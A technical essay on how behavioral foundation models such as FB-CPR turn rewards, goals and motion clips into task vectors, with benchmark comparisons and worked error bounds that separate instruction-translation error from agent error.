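Automatic checks are useful but usually shallow. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) runs each generated function, checks the type and shape of its output, and sends any errors back to the language model. The crawling reward would pass these checks. Xu and colleagues instead judge the robot's behavior against a list of criteria, such as staying upright or keeping its hands off the box. The language model that revises the rewards can't change this list, so it can't make the task easier. But a language model also helps to produce the list from the same instruction. If the person left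 something out or the model misread the instruction, the reward and the test may be wrong in the same way.

### Predicting what a reward will produce

Reading reward code is easier than predicting what an agent will do with it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward that a language model wrote for the walker's walking task. The paper deliberately uses the first version, unrevised, as a starting point to be improved by learning from human preferences. The reward includes the right three quantities (forward speed, an upright torso and torso height), but it penalizes walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which the task penalizes.

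It also combined the three quantities as a weighted sum, so the walker could earn the two posture rewards by standing still. Early in training, when the walker barely moved, it could easily improve only these two rewards, which drew it towards standing still. On this family of tasks, policies learned more slowly with the generated reward than with a simple reward for an upright torso. But on a set of robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards were the best of the three starting points the researchers tried.

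A zero-shot agent would avoid part of this problem, since it doesn't learn the task gradually from a standstill. But it would still be penalized for walking fast and earn part of the reward for standing still.

People misjudge rewards too. Yu and colleagues' planner found movements that no current robot could safely perform, because the reward didn't account for how fast the hand could move. They had to add a penalty for hand speeds above a limit before using a real arm. Xu and colleagues asked their humanoid to rotate a box in place, which it had never practised. A human-designed reward failed, but the revised program succeeded by having the robot walk around the box while pulling it. Specialists designed both rewards, though two cases don't show how often people get rewards wrong.

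These mistakes are easy to make because a person writing or checking a reward mainly thinks about whether the right behaviour scores well. It is harder to think of every other behaviour that scores nearly as well and is easier for that particular agent to carry out. Watching the robot can reveal a problem that reading the code does not. Yu and colleagues taught their four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions, each correcting what the robot had just done. Corrections like these work only if the person can say what is wrong. The team gives "walk gracefully" as an example of a task that is hard to put into words, and suggests showing the system a video instead.

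## One humanoid agent given rewards, goals and motions

Tests of rewards, goals and demonstrations usually involve different agents, bodies and training data, so it is hard to tell how much the kind of instruction matters. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues gave all three to a single agent without changing its networks. The agent was FB-CPR, the forward-backward agent for a simulated humanoid that Meta released as Meta Motivo. Tu and colleagues later used it to test BLS.

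### Learning from recordings of people

The humanoid's state has 358 numbers. A plain forward-backward agent trained by controlling it learned to get up but couldn't stay standing, reached none of the test poses and followed none of the test motions.

FB-CPR also learns from 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing everyday activities. The clips record how the body moves but not which actions would produce the movement. The program cuts out stretches of eight frames and averages B over each one to get a task vector, as with demonstrations. It then trains a discriminator, a network that receives a state and a task vector and estimates the probability D that the pair came from a clip and not from the agent. On each step the agent earns ln(D/(1 − D)), which is high when its movement could pass for the clip that z stands for. The policy π_z learns to choose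 actions that maximize

F(s, a, z)·z + αQ(s, a, z),

where Q is the discounted total of this extra reward and α sets its weight.

Of the task vectors the agent practised on, 60% came from motion clips, 20% from single states it had reached, and 20% from random directions. It therefore practised motions most, goals less, and rewards only as random vectors.

### Three ways to compute z

At test time, each kind of instruction has its own rule.

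- **Reward.** The program scores 100,000 states from the agent's own practice and averages r(s)B(s) with the e^(10r) weighting towards high scores.
- **Goal.** For a pose g with all speeds set to zero, z = B(g).
- **Motion.** At every step, z is proportional to the sum of B over the next 0.3 seconds or so of the recording.

A reward or a goal gives the agent one z for the whole episode, while a motion gives it a new z 30 times a second and therefore much more guidance.

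### Scores for each kind of instruction

The 45 rewards cover standing, walking, jumping, turning, raising the arms, crawling and lying down. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 300 steps. The 50 goals are poses the team picked by hand from the clips, and the 990 test motions are clips left out of training.

The table compares FB-CPR with the best method that trained separately on each task. The relative score is an average over tasks, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the two averages. The last column shows a larger version of FB-CPR, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million.

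| Instruction | Measure | FB-CPR | Best task-specific method | Relative score | Relative score, larger FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Return, out of 300 | 152 | 250 (TD3) | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Goal | Closeness to the pose over the episode | 0.68 | 0.98 (TD3) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Goal | Share of episodes that reach the pose | 0.48 | 0.98 (TD3) | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Motion | Share of clips followed throughout | 0.83 | 0.94 (PHC) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
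| Motion | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 1.39 | 1.09 (Goal-GAIL) | 0.80 | 0.96 |

PHC is designed to follow motions, and Goal-GAIL is a goal-conditioned method that learns from clips. The earth mover's distance measures how far one set of poses must shift to match another, so an agent is penalized little for being slightly early or late.

The raw scores are not comparable across kinds of instruction, even where two of them are percentages. Using the same measure of distance, an agent reaches a goal if its body comes within 2 of the target pose at any moment, but follows a motion only if it stays within 0.5 at every step. The motion test is stricter, but it starts the agent in the first pose of the clip, while the reward and goal tests start it in a pose from the recordings or in a random fall.

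Dividing each score by that of the best task-specific method puts the scores in the same units, but the tests still differ, and each measure now has a different comparison method. TD3 reached nearly every goal, so the relative and raw scores for goals are almost the same. PHC failed on 6% of the motions, so the relative score for motions is higher than the raw one.

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the agent reaches 73.4% of the best task-specific performance overall. This equals the mean of seven relative scores, four of which are for motions because the paper also counts the training clips. If rewards, goals and motions each counted for a third, the figure would be about 68%.

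### Other agents and planners

Several baselines were also trained once and then tested on many tasks. The table gives their raw scores, with a dash where a method was not included in a test.

| Method | Reward | Goals reached | Test motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB-CPR | 152 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| ASE | 106 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Goal-TD3 | – | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Goal-GAIL | – | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| CALM | – | 0.04 | 0.73 |
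| PHC, one agent for all motions | – | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Diffuser | 85 | 0.14 | – |
| MPPI with the real simulator | 179 | 0.73 | – |

ASE is the method most similar to FB-CPR, because it also learns from motion clips and accepts all three kinds of instruction. Goal-TD3 follows motions better than FB-CPR and reaches about as many goals, but it can't take a reward. METRA, which seeks diverse behaviours without clips, earned a return of only 6. It learned to fall over and lie still in different positions, which counted as diverse.

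The last two rows are planners. Diffuser generates possible paths with a diffusion model, and MPPI tries random action sequences in the simulator and refines the best ones. MPPI beat FB-CPR on rewards by 18%, but it needed at least 30 minutes for a ten-second episode, while FB-CPR needed 12 seconds, including computing z. MPPI also had the advantage of exact physics. When it planned with a learned model instead, it earned 3% of TD3's return on nine standing and walking tasks.

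### Where goals and rewards lose

Motions lose the least in relative score. Goals score lower than rewards on reaching the pose but higher on closeness to it, so which of the two loses more depends on the measure.

FB-CPR fails most often on goal poses near the floor. Twelve of the poses involve lying, sitting or supporting the body on hands and knees or feet. FB-CPR reached these in under 2% of episodes, compared with 62% for the other 38 poses. TD3 reached all twelve every time, so the humanoid is physically able to do them. Goal-TD3, which takes the pose directly and has no task vector, reached only one of them, in 18% of episodes, so errors in translating a pose into a task vector probably aren't the main cause. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that FB-CPR struggles with ground movements because they are far from the motion data.

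FB-CPR can get to the floor. When given a reward for lying on its back, it earned 69% of TD3's return. When given a lying pose as its goal, it never came close enough to count as reaching it. Many ways of lying down satisfy the reward, while the goal fixes the position of every joint. The agent often stopped just short of its goal. On one sitting pose, its closeness averaged 0.60, although it never reached the pose.

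Translation error is easier to see in the rewards. Nine tasks ask the humanoid to stand with each wrist at a low, medium or high level. Medium means 1.4 to 1.6 metres, with low below it and high above it, like the middle of the corridor. These are the average returns relative to TD3, which did about equally well on all nine tasks.

| Method | Both wrists low or high (4 tasks) | At least one wrist at medium (5 tasks) |
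|---|---|---|
| FB-CPR | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| ASE | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Diffuser | 0.42 | 0.42 |

FB-CPR and ASE both compress the reward into one task vector, and both do much worse when the target is in the middle. Diffuser doesn't use a task vector and shows no such drop. When Tirinzoni and colleagues combined walking with medium arms, ASE walked naturally but held its arms in the high position, as the corridor agent goes to the end instead of s2. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the medium band is also narrower and FB-CPR's returns on these tasks varied a lot between training runs. But BLS raised the agent's score on the full set of 45 tasks by changing only the task vector, z, and the size of that gain implies that at least a fifth of the shortfall came from z.

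Results on other reward tasks suggest agent error or a lack of suitable clips. The agent earned 90% of TD3's return for holding a crawling position, but 8% for crawling forward at speed and 16% for a handstand. The larger networks considerably improved performance on reward and goal tasks, so the smaller agent's capacity was also a limit.

### Why motions do better

FB-CPR followed 83% of both the training and the test clips, so its motion score doesn't come from memorizing clips. However, the test clips come from the same collections as the training clips, and success varied widely. FB-CPR followed 96% of the test clips in the largest collection but 24% of the handball clips, though there were only five of those.

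Extra practice on motions doesn't seem to explain the lead either. An agent that practised only with task vectors from clips followed motions no better and did worse on rewards. The discriminator matters more. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed z from its input, so that it checked only whether a state looked human, motion following got worse while performance on rewards stayed about the same. The favourable starting pose and the constantly updated z probably help too, but no test isolates their effect.

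### What people thought of the movements

Fifty people watched pairs of videos, one of FB-CPR and one of TD3 trained only on the task shown, without being told which was which. For each of the 45 rewards and 50 goals, they judged whether each agent had succeeded and which one moved more like a person.

On the reward tasks, people found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. They judged the two agents about equally successful, although FB-CPR earned far less reward. The relative score of 0.61 therefore overstates how much worse FB-CPR's behaviour was for somebody who wanted the humanoid to jump or walk. On the goal tasks, people preferred FB-CPR's movement in 69% of cases and TD3's in 6%. The paper contradicts itself about which agent they thought had reached more goals.

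A high score often came with strange movement because the rewards left a lot out. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested this with a deliberately vague reward for running, which paid 1 whenever

v_x² + v_y² > 2,

that is, whenever the horizontal speed was above about 1.4 metres per second. It didn't mention direction, posture or even feet. TD3 found completely unnatural ways to earn it, while FB-CPR ran forward like a person. In a similar test, the reward asked the humanoid to stand with its right foot above either 0.5 or 1.2 metres. The higher position satisfies both rewards, but FB-CPR used a different pose for each.

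The clips can therefore make up for a mistake in how the task is stated when the person wants ordinary human movement. They would help less if the person wanted the humanoid to run backwards but didn't specify it. Natural movement can also hide failure, since people sometimes rated FB-CPR as more human-like on tasks they thought it had failed. FB-CPR also sometimes moved unnaturally, especially when falling or standing.

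### Whether the order holds elsewhere

The larger FB-CPR still did best on motions, and its reward score still fell between its scores on the two goal measures. A separate test with the two-legged walker compares rewards and demonstrations more fairly, because Tirinzoni and colleagues used the same 42 tasks for both. They gave the agent either the reward or one recording of an expert, and scored it both times by its return relative to that of an agent trained on the task.

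| Agent | Training data | Reward | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | RND exploration | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Forward-backward | RND plus expert recordings | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| FB-CPR | Its own practice plus expert recordings | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Without the recordings, which came from other tasks, rewards worked better than demonstrations. Adding the recordings narrowed the gap, and with FB-CPR, demonstrations worked slightly better. Which works better therefore depends on how the agent was trained, and the gap on identical tasks is much smaller than the gap between rewards and motions on the humanoid.

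To prepare BFM-Zero for a physical robot, Li and colleagues varied the simulated physics during training and let the policy use its recent history. On the robot, that single policy followed motions, reached goals and maximized rewards, so all three kinds of instruction can work outside a simulator. Ranking them would also require comparison with a controller trained for each task.

In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features need such complicated training. Their method, RLDP, learns φ by predicting the features of future states from the current features and the actions, with a penalty that stops the features of different states from becoming too similar. They report that it matches or beats more complex methods, and their tests include a humanoid. They compared ways of learning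 features, not kinds of instruction, but the features can affect how well each kind works because all three rules compute z from them. When Tirinzoni and colleagues doubled FB-CPR's task vector from 128 to 256 entries, performance improved slightly on rewards and got slightly worse on goals and motions.

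## How errors in the instruction combine with errors in the agent

FB-CPR sometimes stopped just short of a pose and sometimes held its arms at the wrong height, but its scores don't show exactly how much of the error came from the task vector and how much from the policies. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated each share in a world small enough to allow it. They used Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares that walls divide into four rooms. The agent can move in four directions, nothing is random and the discount factor is 0.95, so they could solve exactly for the best policy and its visits on every task.

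### Three errors in Four Rooms

Each task has a goal square, and the reward falls with distance from it along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 squares. Di Ventura and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first stores a library of policies with their successor features and combines them for each new task. The second, universal successor features, predicts the successor features of any π_z from z. The third is a forward-backward agent. The first two use features that are each 1 inside one block of squares and 0 elsewhere. With nine features, four-by-four blocks cover the grid, and with 104, each square has its own feature.

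Their reward error is a translation error, and their approximation error is an agent error. For the forward-backward agent, their inference error is the loss from an imperfect split into F and B, and it combines both kinds of error. For the library agent, inference error is the loss from having no stored policy that suits the task. This is an agent error, because the agent can lack a suitable policy even when z is exactly right.

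The table shows only the direction in which each error changes as the number of features, d, grows, because Di Ventura and colleagues report these results as curves.

| Error | Successor features with a library | Universal successor features | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | None in their accounting |
| Inference | Grows, and dominates at large d | None | Falls, but dominates |
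| Approximation | Smallest | Larger, and grows | Larger, and grows |

Their sentence about which approximation errors grow is ambiguous, but growth for the two agents that generalise across tasks fits their explanation best.

Smaller blocks reduce the reward error because the fit gives every square in a block the same reward. Suppose the goal has a reward of 1 and lies in the corner of a complete four-by-four block. The average reward in the block is about 0.34, so the fit underestimates the goal's reward by 0.66. With two-by-two blocks the error is 0.19, and with single squares it is zero.

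Adding features also enlarges the space of tasks. A library of fixed size then covers that space more thinly, so the nearest stored policy is further from what the person asked for. Agents that take z as input have to predict more numbers from the same training tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues found that the total error was similar across the three agents and that only its sources differed.

Their experiment is much more controlled than training a real agent. They calculated B directly from the exact visits of the training policies, while a real forward-backward agent learns F and B together from noisy data. Even so, they note that each setting they varied affects several errors at once, so they couldn't isolate the errors completely.

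### A bound on the lost return

For universal successor features, we can derive a limit on how much these errors reduce the agent's performance. Here r is the requested reward, r̂ is the implied reward φ(s)·z, and ‖r − r̂‖∞ is the largest absolute difference between them at any state.

If any policy runs under both rewards, its two returns differ by at most ‖r − r̂‖∞ on the first step, γ times that on the next, and so on. The total difference is at most ‖r − r̂‖∞/(1 − γ), which is 20 times the largest miss when γ is 0.95. The agent can lose return in three places:

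- The best policy for r may earn up to ‖r − r̂‖∞/(1 − γ) less on r̂, so the best possible return on r̂ can be that much lower.
- π_z may fall short of the best return on r̂. This is the agent error, A.
- π_z may earn up to ‖r − r̂‖∞/(1 − γ) less on r than it does on r̂.

Adding these gives

lost return ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ‖r − r̂‖∞ + A.

In Four Rooms, the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 40. The four-by-four block above gives a limit of 26 before any agent error, which is useless because the discounted return can't exceed 20 when rewards are at most 1 per step. Two-by-two blocks give a limit of 7.6, which is low enough to be informative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is useless whenever the largest miss is 0.5 or more, whatever the discount factor.

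The agent error depends on ψ̃, the learned successor features. The agent estimates an action's value as ψ̃·z, and the true value is ψ·z, where ψ belongs to the best policy for r̂. The estimate can therefore be wrong by at most ‖z‖ · ‖ψ − ψ̃‖∞, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. (The product of two lists of numbers is never larger than the product of their lengths.) In their appendix, Di Ventura and colleagues put this in place of A:

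lost return ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ‖r − φ·z‖∞ + ‖z‖ · ‖ψ(·, z) − ψ̃(·, z)‖∞.

### A missing factor

The agent term in this bound is too small, because an agent that acts on its value estimates can lose more return than the error in those estimates. In the four-state corridor, let z be (0, 1), so that the reward is the position, and start the agent at s3. If it steps right and stays at s4, it earns 30. If it stays at s3 for one step and then goes right, it earns 29. Suppose the network estimates 29.4 for stepping right and 29.6 for staying. Both estimates are wrong by 0.6, but the agent stays, and since it faces the same choice at every step, it stays forever and earns 20 instead of 30.

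The reward error is zero and z has length 1, so the bound on the loss is 0.6. But the agent loses 10, or 9 if the first action is fixed before comparing, as it is in the bound.

Barreto and colleagues had already proved the version that covers this case. If an agent's value estimates are wrong by at most ε and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the corridor this gives 20 × 0.6 = 12. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, multiply the reward error and the value error by the same 2/(1 − γ). The factor is missing from the value error in the version that Borsa and colleagues printed, and Di Ventura and colleagues built on that one. With the factor restored, the bound is

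lost return ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (‖r − φ·z‖∞ + ‖z‖ · ‖ψ(·, z) − ψ̃(·, z)‖∞).

In Four Rooms, the factor of 40 now multiplies both terms, so an agent with a small error in its successor features has a much weaker guarantee than the printed bound suggests.

### How the instruction changes the agent's error

The instruction and the agent can't be studied separately, even though their error terms are added, because z appears twice in the agent's term. The length of z multiplies the error in the successor features, and the network's error itself depends on z.

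The effect of z's length is partly a matter of units, since doubling every reward doubles both the return and the loss. But adding a constant to every label also lengthens z, and this can change the agent's choice even though the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose the network's successor features at s3 are (10.01, 29) for staying and (9.99, 30) for stepping right, where the only mistake is an error of 0.01 in each total for the constant feature. With z = (0, 1) the estimates are 29 and 30, and the agent correctly steps right. If the person adds 100 to every label, z becomes (100, 1), the estimates become 1,030 and 1,029, and the agent stays at s3. Rescaling z to a fixed length, as most agents do, wouldn't help because the constant's weight would still be 100 times the position's.

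The other effect comes from how close z is to the task vectors the agent was trained on. Di Ventura and colleagues trained agents on only four tasks, drew new tasks 50 times, and sorted the results by distance from the nearest training task. For the library agent, this distance is the inference error. Universal successor features and forward-backward agents have no separate term for it, so it is part of their approximation error. A single accuracy figure for an agent can therefore mislead, because the same network's error varies with the request.

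### Why forward-backward agents seem to have no reward error

The bound for forward-backward agents contains no implied reward, so Di Ventura and colleagues say that these agents have no explicit reward error. They add that the inference error is closely related to reward error. In the corridor, the two errors are the same loss.

A forward-backward agent whose B has two entries, the standardised constant and position, goes to s1 and stays there when asked to wait at s2. A split with two entries can't reproduce the agent's visits exactly, and the second row of this table shows the closest it can come.

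| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True visits when staying at s1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits according to F and B | 7 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Requested reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Implied reward | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the requested reward by the wrong visits gives 4, and so does multiplying the implied reward by the true visits. The policy's real return is 0, and we can attribute the difference to an error in either the visits or the reward. The forward-backward bound treats the difference as an error in the visits, and the gap between the first two rows is called the factorisation defect.

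Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) give an exact formula for this loss in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. If F is as good as its training loss allows, the value the agent misses is the sum, over all states, of the defect times the miss in the reward. In the table, the defects are 3, −4, −1 and 2, and the misses are −0.4, 0.7, −0.2 and −0.1. The products sum to −4, which lowers the estimate of 4 to the true value of 0.

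This also shows that a defect does no harm when the reward fits the features. If the person had asked for a reward equal to the position, every miss would be zero and the agent would value its policies correctly despite the wrong visits. The bound doesn't account for this. It multiplies the defects by the largest reward and by 3/(1 − γ) + 1, which is 61 in Four Rooms and 31 in the corridor. For the request in the table, the bound on the loss is at least 620, although no policy can earn more than 10.

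Ollivier points out that a forward-backward agent's policies maximize F·z, while its implied reward comes from B alone. The two agree only if F is perfectly trained. Otherwise, the policies may optimize something that no printed reward describes, and he suggests training them on the implied reward instead.

### Agents that share one embedding among several rewards

Di Ventura and colleagues use the term direct methods for agents that learn optimal values from a description of the task, without going through visits. FRE is one, and so are goal-conditioned agents. An encoder turns the reward r into an embedding z, and the network outputs a value estimate Q̃_z. Their bound is

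‖Q*_r − Q̃_z‖∞ ≤ the minimum over r̃ of [ ‖r − r̃‖∞/(1 − γ) + ‖Q*_r̃ − Q̃_z‖∞ ],

where r̃ can be any reward that the encoder gives the same z, and Q*_r is the best possible value under r. If the network has learned the right values for some similar reward with the same embedding, its values for r can't be far off.

Problems start when very different rewards share an embedding. Suppose an encoder gives the same z to a reward of 1 at s1 and a reward of 1 at s4. The network can output only one set of values, so its best compromise is the average. The average is never wrong by more than 1.36, but it sends the agent to whichever end is closer. An agent that starts at s2 when the reward is at s4 goes to s1 and earns 0 instead of 9. Unlike the other bounds, this one limits the error in the value estimate and does not directly limit the agent's loss of return. To bound that loss, we would again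 have to multiply by 2/(1 − γ).

FRE has to compress any reward a user might supply into one short vector, which can lose information. A goal-conditioned agent avoids this problem for goals because its embedding is the goal itself.

### Errors that happen before there is a reward

All of these bounds treat the reward r as correct. If we write r_w for the reward that describes what the person really wants, the same argument gives a longer bound:

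lost return ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (‖r_w − r‖∞ + ‖r − φ·z‖∞ + ‖z‖ · ‖ψ(·, z) − ψ̃(·, z)‖∞).

The new term, the statement error, has the same multiplier as the others. Nobody can calculate it, because anyone who could write down r_w would have given r_w to the agent. For some wishes, such as that of the expert who paces around s2, r_w doesn't exist.

Instructions that don't start as rewards make this worse. For the demonstrator who hesitates at s1 before walking to s4, the bound compares the agent with the best policy for waiting at s1, so an agent that waits there forever has no loss. A language instruction first passes through a language model or a generated video, and a mistake at that stage, such as a missing condition in reward code or a badly drawn kick, becomes part of r before any bound applies.

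### When errors add, cancel or hide each other

When an upper bound is a sum of losses, the combined loss can't exceed that sum but may be smaller in practice. Suppose a person labels the corridor states s1 to s4 with rewards of 1, 0, 0.7 and 0.8, and the agent starts at s2. The best policy steps left to s1 and earns 10. Least squares gives implied rewards of 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64, so a well-trained agent goes right to s4.

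Two badly trained agents serve as a comparison with that one. One always stops one state short of the end it is heading for, and the other confuses left and right. The table lists each agent's return on the person's labels, with the least-squares z and with a corrected z whose implied reward is highest at s1.

| Agent | Least-squares z | Corrected z |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 7.9 | 10 |
| Stops one state short | 7.0 | 0 |
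| Confuses left and right | 10 | 7.9 |

When the agent that stops short is given the least-squares z, the errors add up. It loses 2.1 because z is wrong and another 0.9 because it stops at s3, for a total of 3.

For the agent that confuses left and right, the errors cancel. Going right is optimal under the wrong z, but the agent goes left by mistake and earns the maximum. This is plausible because going right is worth 6.39 on the implied reward and going left 6.1, so errors of about 0.15 in opposite directions in the two value estimates are enough to reverse the choice.

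The wrong z also makes the agent that stops short look better than it is. When the agent heads to the right, stopping short loses it only 0.9, because s3 is nearly as good as s4. With the correct z, it heads for s1, stops at s2 and earns nothing. A designer who corrected z before fixing the agent would see the return drop from 7 to 0 and might conclude that the old z was better.

A formula that Sikchi and colleagues use for their method explains why this is hidden from the agent. The return of any policy on the requested reward equals its return on the implied reward plus its return on the leftover, r − φ·z. In this example the leftovers are 0.39, −0.62, 0.07 and 0.16. Going left would collect 3.9 of leftover reward and going right only 1.51, but the agent compares only the returns on the implied reward. As in the example for the bound of Tu and colleagues, the leftover that is largest in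 size, at s2, affects neither return because neither policy lands there.

### Multiplying success rates

The stages of a system such as RLZero often don't fail independently, so multiplying their success rates can give a wrong estimate of how often the whole system works. If the video generator works for 80% of instructions and the agent for 80% of tasks, the system works 64% of the time only if their failures are independent.

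Suppose each of the two stages fails on 20 of 100 instructions. The system succeeds on 80 if both stages fail on the same 20, and on 60 if they fail on different ones. The system's success rate is the first stage's success rate times the second stage's success rate on the instructions the first stage got right, and that second rate is rarely known.

Failures probably overlap in RLZero, because the generator, the search and the agent all use the same exploration data. If the data contains no kicks, the generator has trouble producing one, the search can't find one and the agent hasn't learned one. Multiplying the stages' success rates would then underestimate overall success. It can also overestimate it, because the agent's 80% might come from tests with clean task vectors, and a slightly wrong video could lead to a z unlike any the agent trained on. The multiplication also assumes that a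 failure at any stage ruins the result, which isn't true of the agent that confuses left and right.

### Three tests that separate the errors

Since the final return doesn't reveal which error caused a failure, a designer has to change one part at a time.

| Test | What a bad result suggests | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent frozen and look for a better z | The agent has a better policy than the one it used | Yes |
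| Train a fresh agent on the implied reward | The pretrained policy is poor for its own reward | In part |
| Print the implied reward and compare its ranking of states with the request | The task vector describes the wrong task | Only as a way of choosing z |

BLS adjusts the task vector z using stored labels. ReLA and LoLA, both introduced by Sikchi and colleagues, adjust it by letting the agent practise the task. ReLA keeps the pretrained value estimate ψ·z, trains a small extra network to predict the return from the part of the reward that ψ·z does not account for, and then changes z to raise the sum of the two. LoLA tries several task vectors close to the current one from the same starting state, measures the reward from each over 50 to 250 steps, and shifts z towards the better ones. LoLA needs a simulator that can be reset to an earlier state.

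The experiments covered four kinds of pretrained agent and 64 tasks. After 300 episodes, agents using the adapted z earned 10–30% more reward than with the original on the maze, walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, and 40–50% more on the humanoid with FB-CPR. LoLA had already gained about 10% and 40%, respectively, after 20 episodes. When all the weights of the humanoid's policy network were adjusted instead, performance collapsed within a few steps and didn't recover quickly. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper, sets up the same search for a good z through interaction, with the agent frozen.

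A gain in this test proves that the agent already had a better policy, but not that the original z was a bad translation. In the corridor, the agent that confuses left and right does better with the wrong z, so a search starting from the corrected z would move away from it. Sikchi and colleagues also found that ReLA and LoLA ended at quite different task vectors with similar returns, so the z that a search finds is weak evidence of what was wrong with the old one. If the search finds nothing better, the agent may have no good policy for the task, or the search may have missed one.

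Training fresh agents separates the two errors most cleanly, because it follows their definitions. A designer trains one new agent on the implied reward and another on the requested reward, then scores both and the pretrained agent on the requested reward. For the agent that stops short, with the least-squares z, the fresh agent trained on the requested reward scores 10, the one trained on the implied reward scores 7.9, and the pretrained agent scores 7.0. Translation therefore loses 2.1, and the agent's own error loses another 0.9. For the agent that confuses left and right, the pretrained agent scores 10 and the fresh agent trained on the implied reward scores 7.9. When the pretrained agent scores higher than that fresh agent, it is a sign that the two errors are cancelling.

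Sikchi and colleagues ran part of this test on the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot. They trained a new value network for 3 million steps, on either the implied or the true reward, and used it to search for z. They kept the policy network frozen, so the result is the best policy they could find among those the agent already had. An agent trained from scratch might do better.

Training on the implied reward with the stored data improved two of the three agents, HILP and Proto Successor Measures, by about 10–15%. A perfectly pretrained agent would gain nothing from this training, so the improvement points to agent error. Training on the implied reward with newly collected data could make the results worse. The proposed explanation is that the features predict rewards poorly in states unlike the training data. Training on the true reward gave consistently better results than training on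 the implied one, so translation error mattered too.

The test requires training a new agent for each task, so it is useful for diagnosing a system but not for running one. The new agent also has to perform well, so Sikchi and colleagues left out the maze, where TD3, the algorithm they used, learns badly from its own exploration.

Printing the implied reward takes seconds and needs no simulator. The program computes φ(s)·z on a sample of states, sorts them, and shows the person the states with the highest implied reward. For a forward-backward agent, the formula is z·C⁻¹B(s), which uses the rescaled features, and it describes what the agent will pursue only to the extent that F is well trained.

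The top of the ranking matters more than a single score for overall agreement. With the labels 1, 0, 0.7 and 0.8, the least-squares z ranks the states s4, s3, s2, s1, and the corrected z ranks them in the opposite order. Each ranking agrees with the labels on three of the six pairs of states, so a rank correlation would give both the same score. But the corrected z sends a well-trained agent to the best state, s1, and the least-squares z sends it away from that state.

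A matching ranking doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Suppose the requested rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 and the implied ones are 1, 0, 0 and 0.9. The order is the same, but under the requested rewards an agent that starts at s4 should walk to s1 for a return of 8.1, while under the implied rewards it does better by staying at s4. BLS relies on a similar comparison when it pushes high-reward states above low-reward ones, but Tu and colleagues use it to choose z, not to predict failures. We therefore don't yet know how often a bad ranking predicts a bad result on real robots. Finding out should take little work because the published agents and reward labels already exist.
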